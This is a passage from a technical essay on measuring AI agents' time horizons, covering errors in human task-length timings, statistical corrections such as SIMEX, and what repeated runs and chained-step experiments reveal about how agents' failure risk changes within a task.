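In METR's March note, Barry measured the errors in both timings and estimates of task length. For timings, he assumed that each person's time equals the true length multiplied by a random factor, with the same spread on every task. He estimated that spread from tasks that several people had completed, and found that about 80% of single timings fall within a factor of 3 of the true length. For estimates, he used tasks that were estimated first and successfully timed later, and about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 4. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore easily have a true length of two hours or thirty.

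On a natural-logarithm scale, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.78 for one timing and 1.05 for an estimate. Averaging n timings divides the variance by n, so with four successful timings, 80% of recorded lengths would be within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length, but long tasks rarely get four. The factor of 4 for estimates may also be too small for long tasks, because Barry could only check estimates for tasks that somebody had finished.

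METR thinks its human times are probably longer than an expert would need, because the people it times know less about each task's background than someone who does similar work every day. On issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. If every recorded time were too long by the same factor, the curve would shift along the logarithmic time axis but keep its shape.

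Errors that depend on task length change the shape of the success curve, and limited evidence suggests that they occur. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on four SWE-bench Verified tasks from the band under 15 minutes, the geometric mean was 33 minutes, compared with the 3.9 minutes they had assigned to that band. Two tasks from the band of one to four hours took 132 minutes on average, close to the assigned 120. The second group is therefore 31 times as long as the first by the assigned times, but only four times as long by the measured times. A success curve plotted against the assigned times would be much too flat over this range, though six tasks are too few to say by how much.

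Experts can also underestimate the length of long tasks. For the financial-modelling tasks in *FrontierFinance* (2026), a finance professional's estimates averaged 12.5 hours, but analysts took more than 18 hours on average, with times from 6.5 to 35 hours. The professional had pictured an efficient analyst following a familiar routine, but the analysts had to meet unfamiliar marking criteria and sometimes also prepare slides.

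### Why the longest recorded times tend to be too long

Even if estimates are too low as often as they are too high, the tasks with the longest recorded times are, on average, shorter than recorded. Suppose a suite has 120 tasks, 40 each with true lengths of 1, 4 and 16 hours. At each length, half of the recorded times are correct, a quarter are one-fourth of the true length, and a quarter are four times the true length. The agent's true success curve is the Weibull with a four-hour horizon and κ = 0.577.

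| Recorded time | Tasks | Tasks that really take this long | True curve at the recorded time | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 0 | 86.9% | 73.2% |
| 1 hour | 30 | 20 | 73.2% | 65.5% |
| 4 hours | 40 | 20 | 50% | 48.7% |
| 16 hours | 30 | 20 | 21.4% | 30.9% |
| 64 hours | 10 | 0 | 3.2% | 21.4% |

Of the tasks recorded at four hours, ten are actually shorter and ten are longer, so the errors nearly cancel. Errors can't cancel at the longest recorded length, because the suite has no longer tasks that could have been underestimated and recorded there. METR's suite similarly has fewer tasks at the longest lengths, and Barry expects the recorded lengths of most of its longest tasks to be overestimates.

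The agent passes 21% of the tasks with a recorded time of 64 hours. That is nearly seven times what its true Weibull curve predicts, and more than twice the 9.8% that the matching log-logistic predicts. Someone comparing curves on the recorded times would reject the correct Weibull in favor of a curve with a heavier tail. A log-logistic fitted to the recorded times has a slope of 0.47, instead of the 0.83 that the true times would give.

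Timing errors also weaken the case against the exponential. Suppose an agent's success rate declines exponentially, again with a four-hour horizon. It would almost never pass a task that really took 64 hours, so a single success on one would almost rule out the exponential. But it would pass 6% of 16-hour tasks, and if some of those are recorded as taking 64 hours, an occasional success at that recorded length is very little evidence against the exponential.

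The effect of these errors on the 50% horizon depends on where the horizon lies in the suite. If an agent's true curve is a log-logistic with β = 0.8 and its horizon is four hours, in the middle of this suite, a log-logistic fitted to the recorded times still gives four hours. If its horizon is 16 hours, at the upper edge, the fit gives about 41 hours. The fitted curve is also too flat, so this agent's 80% horizon drops from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 1 hour 45 minutes. The example exaggerates the effect, since METR's tasks range from seconds to 30 hours and the easier ones limit how far the curve can flatten. Barry expects errors in the same direction in METR's results, with 50% horizons too long for the strongest models and 80% horizons too short for models in general.

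### Timing only the people who finish

The timed tasks have a bias in the other direction, toward times that are too short. Paid time on an HCAST task ended at eight hours, so the recorded time excludes anyone who would have needed twelve.

Barry's spread for single timings gives a rough idea of the size of this bias. Suppose people typically need 16 hours for a task and fail only by running out of time. Just under one in five would finish within eight hours, and the geometric mean of their times would be about 5.2 hours. For a task that typically takes eight hours, half would finish, with a geometric mean of about 4.3 hours. The second task is half as long, but the recorded times differ by only a fifth. The recorded lengths of long tasks would therefore bunch at around five hours, and success would appear to fall more steeply there than it really does.

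Kwa and colleagues suspect for this reason that the ratings of long tasks are too low, whereas Barry suspects that the ratings of the longest tasks are too high. Both could be right, because the downward bias comes from timings and the upward bias is strongest among tasks that have only estimates. However, estimates based on similar timed tasks share the downward bias of those timings.

The standard remedy in survival analysis is to treat an attempt that stopped after eight hours as evidence that the task takes longer than eight hours. But many people stopped for reasons unrelated to the task's length, so their attempts provide little evidence of it. Barry lists accounting for failed human attempts as a change he has not yet made.

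### Adding noise in order to remove it

Barry couldn't recover the true lengths, so he used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It makes the errors worse by known amounts, observes how the horizon responds, and projects that response back to a point with no errors. In his version, it works as follows:

1. Set the size of the existing errors. Barry used a variance of 0.78²/n for a task with n successful timings and 1.05² for an estimate. He treated the tasks that take seconds as exact.
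2. Choose a noise level λ and multiply each recorded time by a random factor whose variance, on the logarithmic scale, is λ times the existing one. The total error variance is then (1 + λ) times the original.
3. Refit the success curve. Barry did this on 200 simulated datasets for each value of λ.
4. Fit a formula to the results. He assumed that the horizon changes by a factor of e^(cλ) and estimated c.
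5. Set λ to −1, which makes the total error variance zero. The corrected horizon is the observed one multiplied by e^(−c).

For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowers the log-logistic 50% horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and the Weibull 50% horizon by 39%, to 6 hours 49 minutes. The last two columns of the table are rough calculations from the corrected horizons, which Barry estimated separately at 50% and 80%.

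| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon before | 50% horizon after | 80% horizon after | Success at 40 hours | Success at 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, own slope | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 22% | 11% |
| Log-logistic, own slope, at most 99.5% success | 11 h 15 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min | 18% | 8% |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min | 11% | 1% |
| Log-logistic, common slope | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 20% | 9% |

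The correction reduces the ratio of the longest 50% horizon to the shortest from 1.44 to 1.15. On the private tasks alone, all four horizons lie between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. The common-slope curve barely changes, probably because its slope depends on all the agents, most of which have horizons well inside the suite's range.

But the two curves disagree more about long tasks after the correction, so the errors had partly hidden how much the choice of curve matters. Before the correction, the ordinary log-logistic predicted 33% success at forty hours and the Weibull 27%. Now the log-logistic predicts twice the Weibull's rate at forty hours and about eleven times its rate at 120 hours. Correcting the errors makes both curves steeper and shortens the horizon, so 120 hours is a larger multiple of the horizon and lies further out in the tail.

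For models before Opus 4.5, the correction makes little difference to the 50% horizon but consistently raises the 80% horizon. Errors in task length affect the trend over time even less. When Kwa and colleagues multiplied every recorded time by a random factor, their forecast of when agents will reach a one-month horizon barely changed.

SIMEX's main weakness is its last step, extrapolating to zero error, because researchers can add noise to the data but can't remove it. Barry's 36% reduction implies that doubling the error variance lengthens the estimated horizon by about 57% on average. A straight line through the same average would put the error-free horizon at about 5 hours 10 minutes instead of 7 hours 38 minutes, and the simulations at that noise level fit both equally well. When the simulations added as much noise as Barry thinks the data already contain, the 95% range for the change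 in the horizon ran from zero to a 150% increase. He concluded that he couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60% for the strongest models.

### Capping the longest tasks at eight hours

In a simpler test that needs no extrapolation back to zero error, Barry changed every recorded time above eight hours to exactly eight. This limit is conservative because he thinks several tasks really do take that long. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%, while those of older models and the 80% horizons changed less.

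Shortening recorded times should shorten horizons even if the original times were correct, so the fall in horizons is weak evidence of error. Barry gave more weight to the finding that some models kept horizons above eight hours, which suggests that a few wildly overestimated tasks are not the main cause of their long horizons. The cap also leaves some errors uncorrected, such as a two-hour task recorded as taking six hours.

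The test can't show the shape of the tail because it assigns all 31 long tasks the same length. Any estimated success rate beyond eight hours therefore comes entirely from the formula.

### When the true times scatter around the recorded ones

Both SIMEX and the argument that the recorded lengths of the longest tasks are overestimates assume classical error, in which the recorded time scatters around the true one. Timings fit this assumption because a task has some typical length, and the person METR times may be unusually fast or slow.

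In Berkson error, the true times scatter around the recorded one. RE-Bench's fixed eight-hour rating is probably closer to this, since the times people would need presumably fall both above and below eight hours. An expert who gives a group of similar tasks the same round figure introduces the same kind of error.

The difference matters most for the longest tasks. Under Berkson error, tasks with a recorded time of 16 hours take 16 hours on average (on the logarithmic scale), so the longest recorded times are not systematically too long. The success curve still flattens a little, because tasks with the same recorded length differ in difficulty. With errors as large as Barry's for estimates, a slope of β = 0.8 falls only to about 0.72, and the 50% horizon doesn't change.

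SIMEX cannot distinguish classical errors from Berkson errors. The noise it adds is always classical, so adding more can lengthen the horizon even if the original errors were pure Berkson. Extrapolating back then corrects for a bias that the original errors did not cause. Zhao calculated the resulting overcorrection for an estimate based on repeated runs, not for the horizon itself. The overcorrection was 5.5% using Barry's error size for a single timing and 9.9% using his error size for estimates.

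Since most of the long tasks have only estimates, part of the 36% reduction for Opus 4.6 could be this sort of overcorrection. Tasks with both an estimate and successful timings could show how much. In a regression of log timed length on log estimated length, pure Berkson error gives a slope of 1 and classical error gives a lower slope. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures time horizons for AI models that answer without writing out their reasoning, fits this kind of regression to 1,075 pairs of real and estimated times. Its estimates come from Claude Opus 4.7 and are off by a factor of about 1.7 on average. Barry has the pairs for a similar regression on METR's tasks, but they leave out every task that nobody finished under timed conditions, and those probably include most of the 26 long tasks without measured times.

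## What repeated runs of the same task can reveal

Repeated runs of the same task provide some evidence of whether an agent's risk of failing rises or falls as it works through the task. More tasks of every length would make a success curve more precise, but would not show this. METR has already released tens of thousands of runs.

### A falling hazard that no task has

Take an agent that faces two equally large groups of tasks. Its half-life is one hour on the harder tasks and eight hours on the easier ones. The hazard is constant within every task, at 0.69 per hour on the harder ones and 0.087 on the easier ones. With t in hours, the pooled success curve is

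S(t) = ½ · 2^(−t) + ½ · 2^(−t/8)

| Human time | Success on harder tasks | Success on easier tasks | Pooled success | Harder tasks' share of successes | Pooled hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 91.7% | 70.9% | 35% | 0.30 |
| 2 hours | 25% | 84.1% | 54.5% | 23% | 0.23 |
| 4 hours | 6.3% | 70.7% | 38.5% | 8% | 0.14 |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25.2% | 0.8% | 0.091 |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 25% | 12.5% | practically 0 | 0.087 |

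The pooled hazard starts at 0.39 for the shortest tasks and falls by more than three-quarters, although no task's hazard changes. As tasks get longer, the agent fails the harder ones much sooner, so its successes come increasingly from the easier ones. A Weibull curve through the pooled rates at one and eight hours has κ = 0.67, which is within the range Hamilton found for leading models. Ord took that range as evidence that the hazard declines during a task.

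An agent whose hazard really declines could also produce the same pooled curve. Suppose all tasks of a given length are equally hard, and this agent's hazard falls from 0.39 to 0.087 as it works. Its success rate would match the first agent's at every length, so adding more tasks of any length could not distinguish the two.

### What a success curve can rule out

Zhao worked out how far this ambiguity extends, in a preprint from November 2026. In Zhao's model, an agent passes a task of length t with probability

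p = exp(−Z · (t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k is the within-task shape. As with the Weibull's κ, the hazard falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Each task has its own multiplier Z, which represents hidden differences in difficulty. The multipliers can have any distribution, as long as it is the same for short and long tasks. Averaging p over the multipliers gives the success curve S(t).

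Zhao proves that every log-logistic success curve with β at or below 1 is a mixture of constant-hazard curves. For example, if the hazards of different tasks follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, averaging their success curves gives exactly 1/(1 + t/h), the log-logistic curve with β = 1. For β below 1, the hazards have to vary more widely. For β above 1, the pooled hazard rises before it falls, so the curve can't be a mixture of constant hazards, whose pooled hazard never rises.

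More generally, a log-logistic curve with slope β is compatible with every k from β upwards, but with no smaller k. The curve starts too flat for a smaller k, because the average multiplier would have to be zero and the agent would never fail. A Weibull curve also sets a lower limit on k, so a fitted κ of 0.6 implies only that k is at least 0.6.

In this model, a success curve can therefore show that the hazard rises but never that it falls. The two published horizons are enough to check this, because β is at most 1 whenever the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's 80% horizons are typically that short, so falling, constant and rising hazards all remain possible.

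Zhao also simulated an agent with a constant hazard within each task, on tasks that varied widely in difficulty. A Weibull fitted to its results had κ = 0.53, even lower than the values near 0.6 that Ord found persuasive.

### Passing the same task twice

If two runs of a task are independent, the agent passes both with probability p². In Zhao's model,

p² = exp(−2Z · (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z · (2^(1/k) · t/s)^k)

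Passing a task twice is therefore as hard as passing, once, a task with the same multiplier that is 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for every task, so it also holds for the average. If S₂(t) is the probability that two runs of a task of length t both succeed, then

S₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) · t)

This holds for the agent with the two groups of tasks. Its hazard is constant within each task, so k = 1 and the factor is 2. At eight hours, it passes an easier task twice with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, and almost never passes a harder one twice, so the pooled rate of double success is 12.5%. At sixteen hours, it passes a single run of an easier task with probability 25% and almost never passes a harder one, so the pooled rate of single success is also 12.5%.

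Four processes can produce this agent's success curve. For each process, the table shows how often it would lead to two successes on eight-hour tasks, and the task length at which a single run would succeed that often.

| Within tasks | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed | Matching length for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard tasks, falling hazard | 25.2% | 6.3% | 23.8 hours |
| Harder and easier tasks, constant hazards | 25.2% | 12.5% | 16 hours |
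| Wider spread of difficulty, rising hazards (k = 2) | 25.2% | 18.8% | 11.3 hours |
| The agent always passes or always fails each task | 25.2% | 25.2% | 8 hours |

The more often runs of the same task agree, the more of the pooled decline must come from differences between tasks, and the less the matching length exceeds the actual length. Zhao shows that this reasoning doesn't depend on the Weibull formula. The average hazard up to time t is the total hazard accumulated by then, divided by t. If this average never rises as a task goes on, the matching length is at least double the actual length. A matching length of less than double is therefore evidence that the average hazard rises over at least part of the range.

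At around two hours, close to GPT-5's horizon on the 2025 suite, its tasks split evenly into always passed, always failed and mixed. If it passes the mixed tasks half the time, two runs both succeed 41.7% of the time. If passing a task twice is as hard as passing a task 2^(1/k) times as long once, a log-logistic curve with slope β gives a double-success rate of 1/(1 + 2^(β/k)) at the 50% horizon. Setting this equal to 41.7% and using Zhao's slope of 1.11 for GPT-5 on that suite gives a 1/k of about 0.44. By this rough calculation, passing a two-hour task twice would be about as hard as passing a task of 2 hours 40 minutes once, whereas a constant hazard would make it as hard as passing a four-hour task once.

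Repeated runs can provide evidence about the hazard without tasks far beyond an agent's horizon. Suppose an agent with a four-hour horizon and β = 0.8 attempts each of a set of four-hour tasks twice. Its two runs have the same outcome on 73% of the tasks if the hazards are constant and on 86% if k = 2. If researchers know that the agent passes half of all runs at this length, they need about 77 independent tasks to tell these cases apart. Detecting a falling hazard is harder, because k can't be lower than β. Even at the minimum, k = 0.8, the runs have the same outcome on 67% of tasks, and distinguishing that from a constant hazard takes about 400 tasks.

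Economists have studied the same ambiguity in unemployment. If people who have been unemployed for longer are less likely to find work, either long unemployment harms their prospects or those with the best prospects found jobs first. As Zhao notes, econometricians showed in the 1990s that observing several spells of unemployment for the same person can separate the two explanations. Repeated benchmark runs are less informative because they record only whether the agent passed, not when it went wrong.

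### Zhao's estimates from METR's runs

Zhao applied the method to METR's two published sets of run results. The first, for the 2025 suite, has 41,629 runs, and the second, for Time Horizon 1.1, has 24,008. They share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

The estimate for each model takes three steps:

1. Fit a log-logistic curve to the success rate of single runs.
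2. Calculate how often pairs of runs both succeed on each task. For example, a model that passes four of its six runs has six double successes among 15 possible pairs, or 40%.
3. Slide the fitted curve towards shorter lengths, without changing its slope on a logarithmic time axis, until it matches the double successes. The distance, measured in doublings of task length, is the estimate of 1/k.

The distance is exactly one doubling when the hazard is constant, more than one when it falls, and less than one when it rises. Zhao gives large task families less weight, as METR does, and gets 95% intervals by resampling families.

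Runs launched together may share a fault, such as a network outage, so Zhao also made estimates using only cross-batch pairs, in which the two runs come from batches that started at least an hour apart. The table gives these estimates for the leading models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. A dash means the release provides no eligible estimate.

| Model | 1/k on the 2025 suite | 1/k on Time Horizon 1.1 |
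|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.76) | – |
| o3 | 0.39 (0.17 to 0.76) | 0.46 (0.21 to 0.88) |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.54) | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16 to 0.79) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.61) | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 0.67 (0.37 to 1.19) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.97) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.05) |

On the 2025 suite, all five intervals lie below 1, which is evidence of a rising hazard if the method's assumptions hold. On Time Horizon 1.1, three of the five intervals do. The difference between the suites is small, since the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 barely includes 1 and every estimate is below 0.7. With all pairs of runs instead of only cross-batch pairs, nine of the ten leading models on Time Horizon 1.1 have intervals below 1.

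The result is much weaker for tasks with measured human times. When Zhao used only these tasks from Time Horizon 1.1, none of the ten intervals lay entirely below 1, partly because there were fewer tasks. Leaving out the 29% with estimated times would widen the intervals by about a fifth if all tasks were equally informative, and probably by more for leading models, since most of the long tasks have only estimated times.

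The estimates also increased. Among the models Zhao could analyse on this suite, the median 1/k was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with baselined tasks and 0.98 with estimated tasks. The last figure covers only 13 models instead of 20, so the three are not fully comparable, but it is still odd that both parts of the suite have a higher median than the whole. Pooling the tasks could change how often runs appear to agree if baselined and estimated tasks follow different success curves and their proportions change with length. Zhao lists this and timing errors as possible explanations, but could not establish either.

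Zhao also looked for models whose interval for 1/k lies entirely above 1, which would indicate a falling hazard, and found none in more than 600 combinations of model and analysis choices. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling hazard, not as evidence against one. The search was unlikely to find one anyway, because 1/k can't exceed 1/β in the statistical model, and 1/β is at most 1.26 for seven of the ten leading models on Time Horizon 1.1. Most of their intervals are at least 0.5 wide, so even the steepest fall that their success curves allow would often have given an interval that includes 1.

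Of the 32 models that Zhao could analyse on the 2025 suite, 15 have success curves with a fitted slope above 1, which points to a rising hazard even without repeated runs. They include two of the five leading models, o3 (1.07) and GPT-5 (1.11). But these slopes have no confidence intervals, and GPT-5's drops to 0.79 on Time Horizon 1.1. Repeated runs matter more for models with slopes below 1, because their hazard could be rising, falling or constant.

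Zhao is the preprint's sole author, and AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the mathematics, coding and drafting. Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results. The main formula is easy to verify because it takes only two lines of algebra. The analysis of METR's data involves many more choices, so it is harder to check, though the code is public. In Zhao's simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 88 to 95% of the time, so GPT-5.3-Codex's upper limit of 0.97 is weak evidence that its true value is below 1. Zhao also did not correct for calculating so many intervals.

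Merlet Echavarría's October 2026 preprint, *The reliability gap*, measures how much shorter than an agent's 50% horizon a task must be for the agent to have an even chance of passing it four times out of four. According to Zhao, the average factor across models is 2.33 on the 2025 suite and 2.39 on Time Horizon 1.1. With a factor of 2.39, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could pass four runs in a row half the time on tasks of about five hours. If the hazard were constant, the factor would be 4, because four runs carry four times the total hazard of one. Zhao calculates that the two averages correspond to 1/k of about 0.61 and 0.63. They come from the same METR runs, so they add little independent evidence, but they suggest that the low values do not depend on the details of Zhao's fitting procedure. Merlet Echavarría interprets the factor as a gap in reliability and does not model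 how the hazard changes within a task.

### Runs that fail together

The method attributes agreement between runs to the task, but runs can also agree because of how the test works. If an agent always picks its most probable next word, its runs of a task will be nearly identical, so they will nearly always agree and k will appear extremely large. In one of Zhao's examples, even a correlation of 0.1 unrelated to difficulty lowers the estimate of 1/k from 0.5 to 0.37.

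Zhao tested for this by comparing pairs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. Across all models, the excess correlation within batches was close to zero on both suites, at −0.04 (−0.18 to 0.09) on Time Horizon 1.1 and 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) on the 2025 suite. For the leading models on Time Horizon 1.1, the upper limit was 0.07, well below the correlation of at least 0.26 needed to raise any of their estimates to 1. However, the test has low power and detected a true excess correlation of 0.1 in only 5 to 13% of simulations.

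For the leading models on the 2025 suite, the interval for the excess correlation runs from −0.43 to 0.82, which excludes very little. The finding that all five have a rising hazard therefore depends on the cross-batch pairs.

Cross-batch pairs don't help if every batch has the same fault. If an agent solves a task but a broken scoring program rejects the answer every time, the task looks impossible, and the agreement between runs looks like evidence for a high k. METR removed or revised many faulty tasks when it created Time Horizon 1.1. This could be one reason the estimates for o3 and GPT-5 are higher on that suite than on the older one, but Zhao did not test it.

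### Hidden difficulty and task length

The formula for double success also holds only if the multipliers have the same distribution at every length. If hour-long tasks are mostly routine and eight-hour tasks include both routine work and research problems, comparing the two reflects differences in the kind of work as well as in length. Zhao constructed two examples in which the mix of task sources changes with length. The true value of 1/k was 0.5 in both, but the estimate was 0.70 in one and 0.32 in the other.

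METR's suite provides evidence against the assumption. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. If the multipliers had the same distribution throughout that range, a 30-minute task would carry a much higher risk of failure than a 2-minute one, unless agents almost never fail between the second and the thirtieth minute. It seems more likely that the longer tasks in this range are easier per minute of human time.

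This probably matters less for the leading models, which pass most tasks that short. When Zhao left out all tasks under eight minutes and used all pairs of runs, nine of the ten intervals on Time Horizon 1.1 were still below 1. The same was true when Zhao used only HCAST tasks. But giving every task the same weight reduced the number to six.

Researchers can also break the assumption by selecting tasks according to their results. Dropping tasks that every model passes or every model fails, because they don't help to rank the models, removes tasks on which runs agree. In one of Zhao's examples, this raises the estimate of 1/k from its true value of 1 to 1.69, so a constant hazard looks like a steeply falling one. In simulations based on METR's data, the same filtering raised the estimate by 0.15 to 0.32. The problem can also arise if researchers decide how often to repeat a task based on both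 its difficulty and its length.

Errors in the recorded human times are less of a threat to the finding of a rising hazard. These errors raise the estimate of 1/k if recorded times scatter around the true ones, by about 6 to 11% in Zhao's examples, and leave it unchanged if true times scatter around the recorded ones.

### Long tasks are still needed for the matching length

Researchers can convert a double success rate into a matching task length only if they know how often single runs succeed on longer tasks. With a constant hazard, double success on a 30-hour task is as likely as single success on a 60-hour task, but METR's suite has no tasks that long. With 1/k at 0.45, the matching length is about 41 hours, which is also longer than any task in the suite. For the longest tasks in the suite, the method therefore depends on the shape of the success curve beyond the data.

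Zhao fills in the missing part with the log-logistic. If that formula is wrong, sliding the curve can give the wrong distance, and Zhao could not set a general limit on the error. Zhao also tried a version that assumes no formula, only that success never rises with length. Every interval then included 1 and was too wide to provide much information.

Triple successes provide a partial check on the statistical model. If it is right, an agent is as likely to pass a task three times in a row as to pass a task 3^(1/k) times as long once. In the example with two groups of tasks, triple success at eight hours and single success at 24 hours are both about 6.3%. In METR's data, double and triple successes gave significantly different values of k for five of 20 AI models on Time Horizon 1.1 and three of 31 on the 2025 suite. We would expect this for about one in twenty by chance, so the Time Horizon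 1.1 results show some sign that the statistical model doesn't fit. Among leading AI models, only one failed the check on Time Horizon 1.1, and none failed it on the 2025 suite.

### Compounding mistakes or harder tasks

Even if all these assumptions hold, k describes a hazard only if a long task also behaves like a short one that keeps going. METR's data can't show whether this is true, because each task has only one length.

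If the assumption is right, the low estimates of 1/k mean that agents become more likely to fail as they work. GPT-5's estimate of 0.45 on Time Horizon 1.1 corresponds to k = 2.2, so its hazard would more than double each time it got twice as far into a task. We would expect this if small mistakes accumulate and make later steps harder.

Without that assumption, a high k has a more ordinary explanation. Suppose each task depends on a single idea, which the agent either always finds or never finds, and longer tasks tend to need harder ideas. All runs of a task then agree, and the estimate of 1/k is zero. If k described a hazard, this would mean that the agent cannot fail before some point in each task and is certain to fail then, although it might be missing the idea from the first minute. In this case, k measures how quickly tasks get harder for the agent as they get longer for people. Zhao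 accepts that METR's data fit both explanations.

Another October 2026 preprint, Mahendrakar's *Three hazards under one horizon*, also warns against equating these descriptions. According to Zhao, it argues that constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic accounts of failure describe different levels of the same data. It recommends running each task repeatedly and reporting how success rates are distributed across tasks.

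Such a distribution would be useful even to someone with no interest in hazards. Suppose an agent has a four-hour horizon and β = 0.8, and its curve holds far beyond the tested lengths. It would then pass about 14% of forty-hour tasks. Once it had passed a particular forty-hour task, its chance of passing that task again would be 61% if k = 1 and 78% if k = 2. A company that planned to use the agent repeatedly on the same kind of project would therefore learn more from one successful trial if k = 2. This would be true whether the agent fails because its mistakes compound or because some projects are too hard for it. To find out which explains its failures, researchers have to observe the same task at several lengths.

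## Experiments that vary task length directly

Researchers can test the same task at several lengths by building it from repeatable steps. They design one kind of step, such as adding a number to a running total, and a program chains together as many as they want. The program also computes the right answer, so nobody has to mark the results, and nobody has to time a person to measure the task's length. Because every step should be equally hard, researchers can attribute a fall in success to length more safely than they can with METR's suite.

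Chaining short steps together makes long tasks very easy to produce. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, generated chains of 50,000 additions. At ten seconds per addition, one chain would take a person about 139 hours, while METR's longest task takes 30 hours. METR would not count the chain as a 139-hour task, though, because several people could divide up the additions.

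If every step succeeds independently with probability r, an agent completes H steps with probability r^H. This geometric decline is the exponential curve with length counted in steps. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, rising to 693 steps if it gets 99.9% right. If each step takes a person the same amount of time, the curve has the same shape in steps as in minutes, so we can compare it with the curves fitted to METR's tasks.

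### Where a geometric decline fits

Shubhra Mittal built four such tasks for *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*. In the ledger task, the agent keeps several account balances up to date. In refchain, it tracks one variable through a series of assignments mixed with distractions, and in cipher it applies a series of edits to a short string. In ToolQA, it follows a hidden chain by calling a tool that reveals only the next link. Mittal tested nine models, six of them open models with 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters, on chains of 2 to 32 steps (up to 16 for ToolQA).

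For each of the 36 pairs of model and task, Mittal used AIC to compare three shapes of decline: geometric, straight-line, and threshold, where success stays near 100% up to some length and then collapses. The geometric decline fit best in 28 pairs and the threshold in the other 8. The rate of decline depended heavily on the task. For the strongest models, success fell most slowly on refchain. Every model declined faster on cipher than on refchain or ledger, because one wrong edit in cipher spoils everything after it.

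The 28 wins show that a constant failure rate usually describes these results better than a cliff or a straight line does. Mittal did not test a Weibull or log-logistic curve, so a Weibull whose hazard rises or falls moderately might fit them as well or better.

A constant failure rate per step fits the ToolQA results poorly. All four models in the table completed every two-step chain. The last column shows the square of the success rate at 8 steps, which is what a constant failure rate predicts for 16 steps.

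| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Geometric prediction for 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |

GPT-4o-mini's success rate collapsed between 4 and 8 steps, and the three larger models' rates fell much faster after 8 steps than before. The published rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs at each length. Even with so few runs, the results make a constant failure rate unlikely for any of these four models. But a sample this small can also produce odd results elsewhere, such as a smaller model that did better on 16 steps than on 4.

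Mittal argues that the hazard rises during a run, because average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This is weak evidence, since the hazard concerns only runs with no earlier mistake. The agents tended to make their first mistake about a third of the way through and rarely recovered from it, so its effects would lower accuracy in the last third even if the hazard were constant.

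Mittal's projections to longer tasks also show the effect of combining results with different failure rates. The projected success rate is 42% at 8 steps and 24% at 100, but an agent with the average per-step reliability of 0.61 would complete only about 2% of 8-step tasks. No single geometric curve passes through both projections either. An average of many geometric curves could, because the few model-task pairs with nearly perfect steps would supply almost all the successes at 100 steps. Mixed failure rates can therefore hide a constant hazard, as they can in METR's suite.

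### Abrupt failure on longer chains

In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rejected the geometric decline. They had five models replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, add long whole numbers, and multiply strings of quantum operators symbol by symbol. The models could not use tools such as a calculator. Most of the 19 curves are based on several thousand problems each, far more than any of Mittal's.

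On all 19 success curves, the exponential scored at least 35 points worse than a function that falls more abruptly, on a version of AIC adjusted for correlated answers. Hou and colleagues compared four such functions. The stretched exponential, also called the Weibull, fit best on 14 of the 19 curves. Its shape parameter κ is above 1 here, but below 1 in the fits to METR's tasks. The four functions' estimates of the task length at 50% success were usually within 6% of each other.

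The length at which success fell to 50% varied widely between tasks. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 21 letters in a task with a 13-letter alphabet and 344 digits in another task. These lengths correspond to average failure rates of about 3.2% per letter and 0.2% per digit. A hundred-step task can therefore be easy or nearly impossible for the same model, depending on the kind of step.

Inferring from an abrupt fall in success that the hazard rises during a run requires the assumption Zhao identified, that a longer task behaves like a shorter one that continues. The failure rate could instead be constant throughout each run but proportional to the total length N, so that an 80-letter string is riskier than a 40-letter one from the first letter. Success would then fall as exp(−cN²), a Weibull with κ = 2. Something like this could have happened here, because each prompt contained ten problems, and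 ten long problems may be harder to handle from the start than ten short ones.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether splitting a task helps. Under a constant failure rate, splitting should make no difference. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied the operator strings in parts, its 50% length rose from about 80 symbols to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of this benefit because it often made mistakes when combining the parts.

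### How earlier mistakes affect later steps

Researchers have to score each step to find out whether risk changes within a run. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. A step counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

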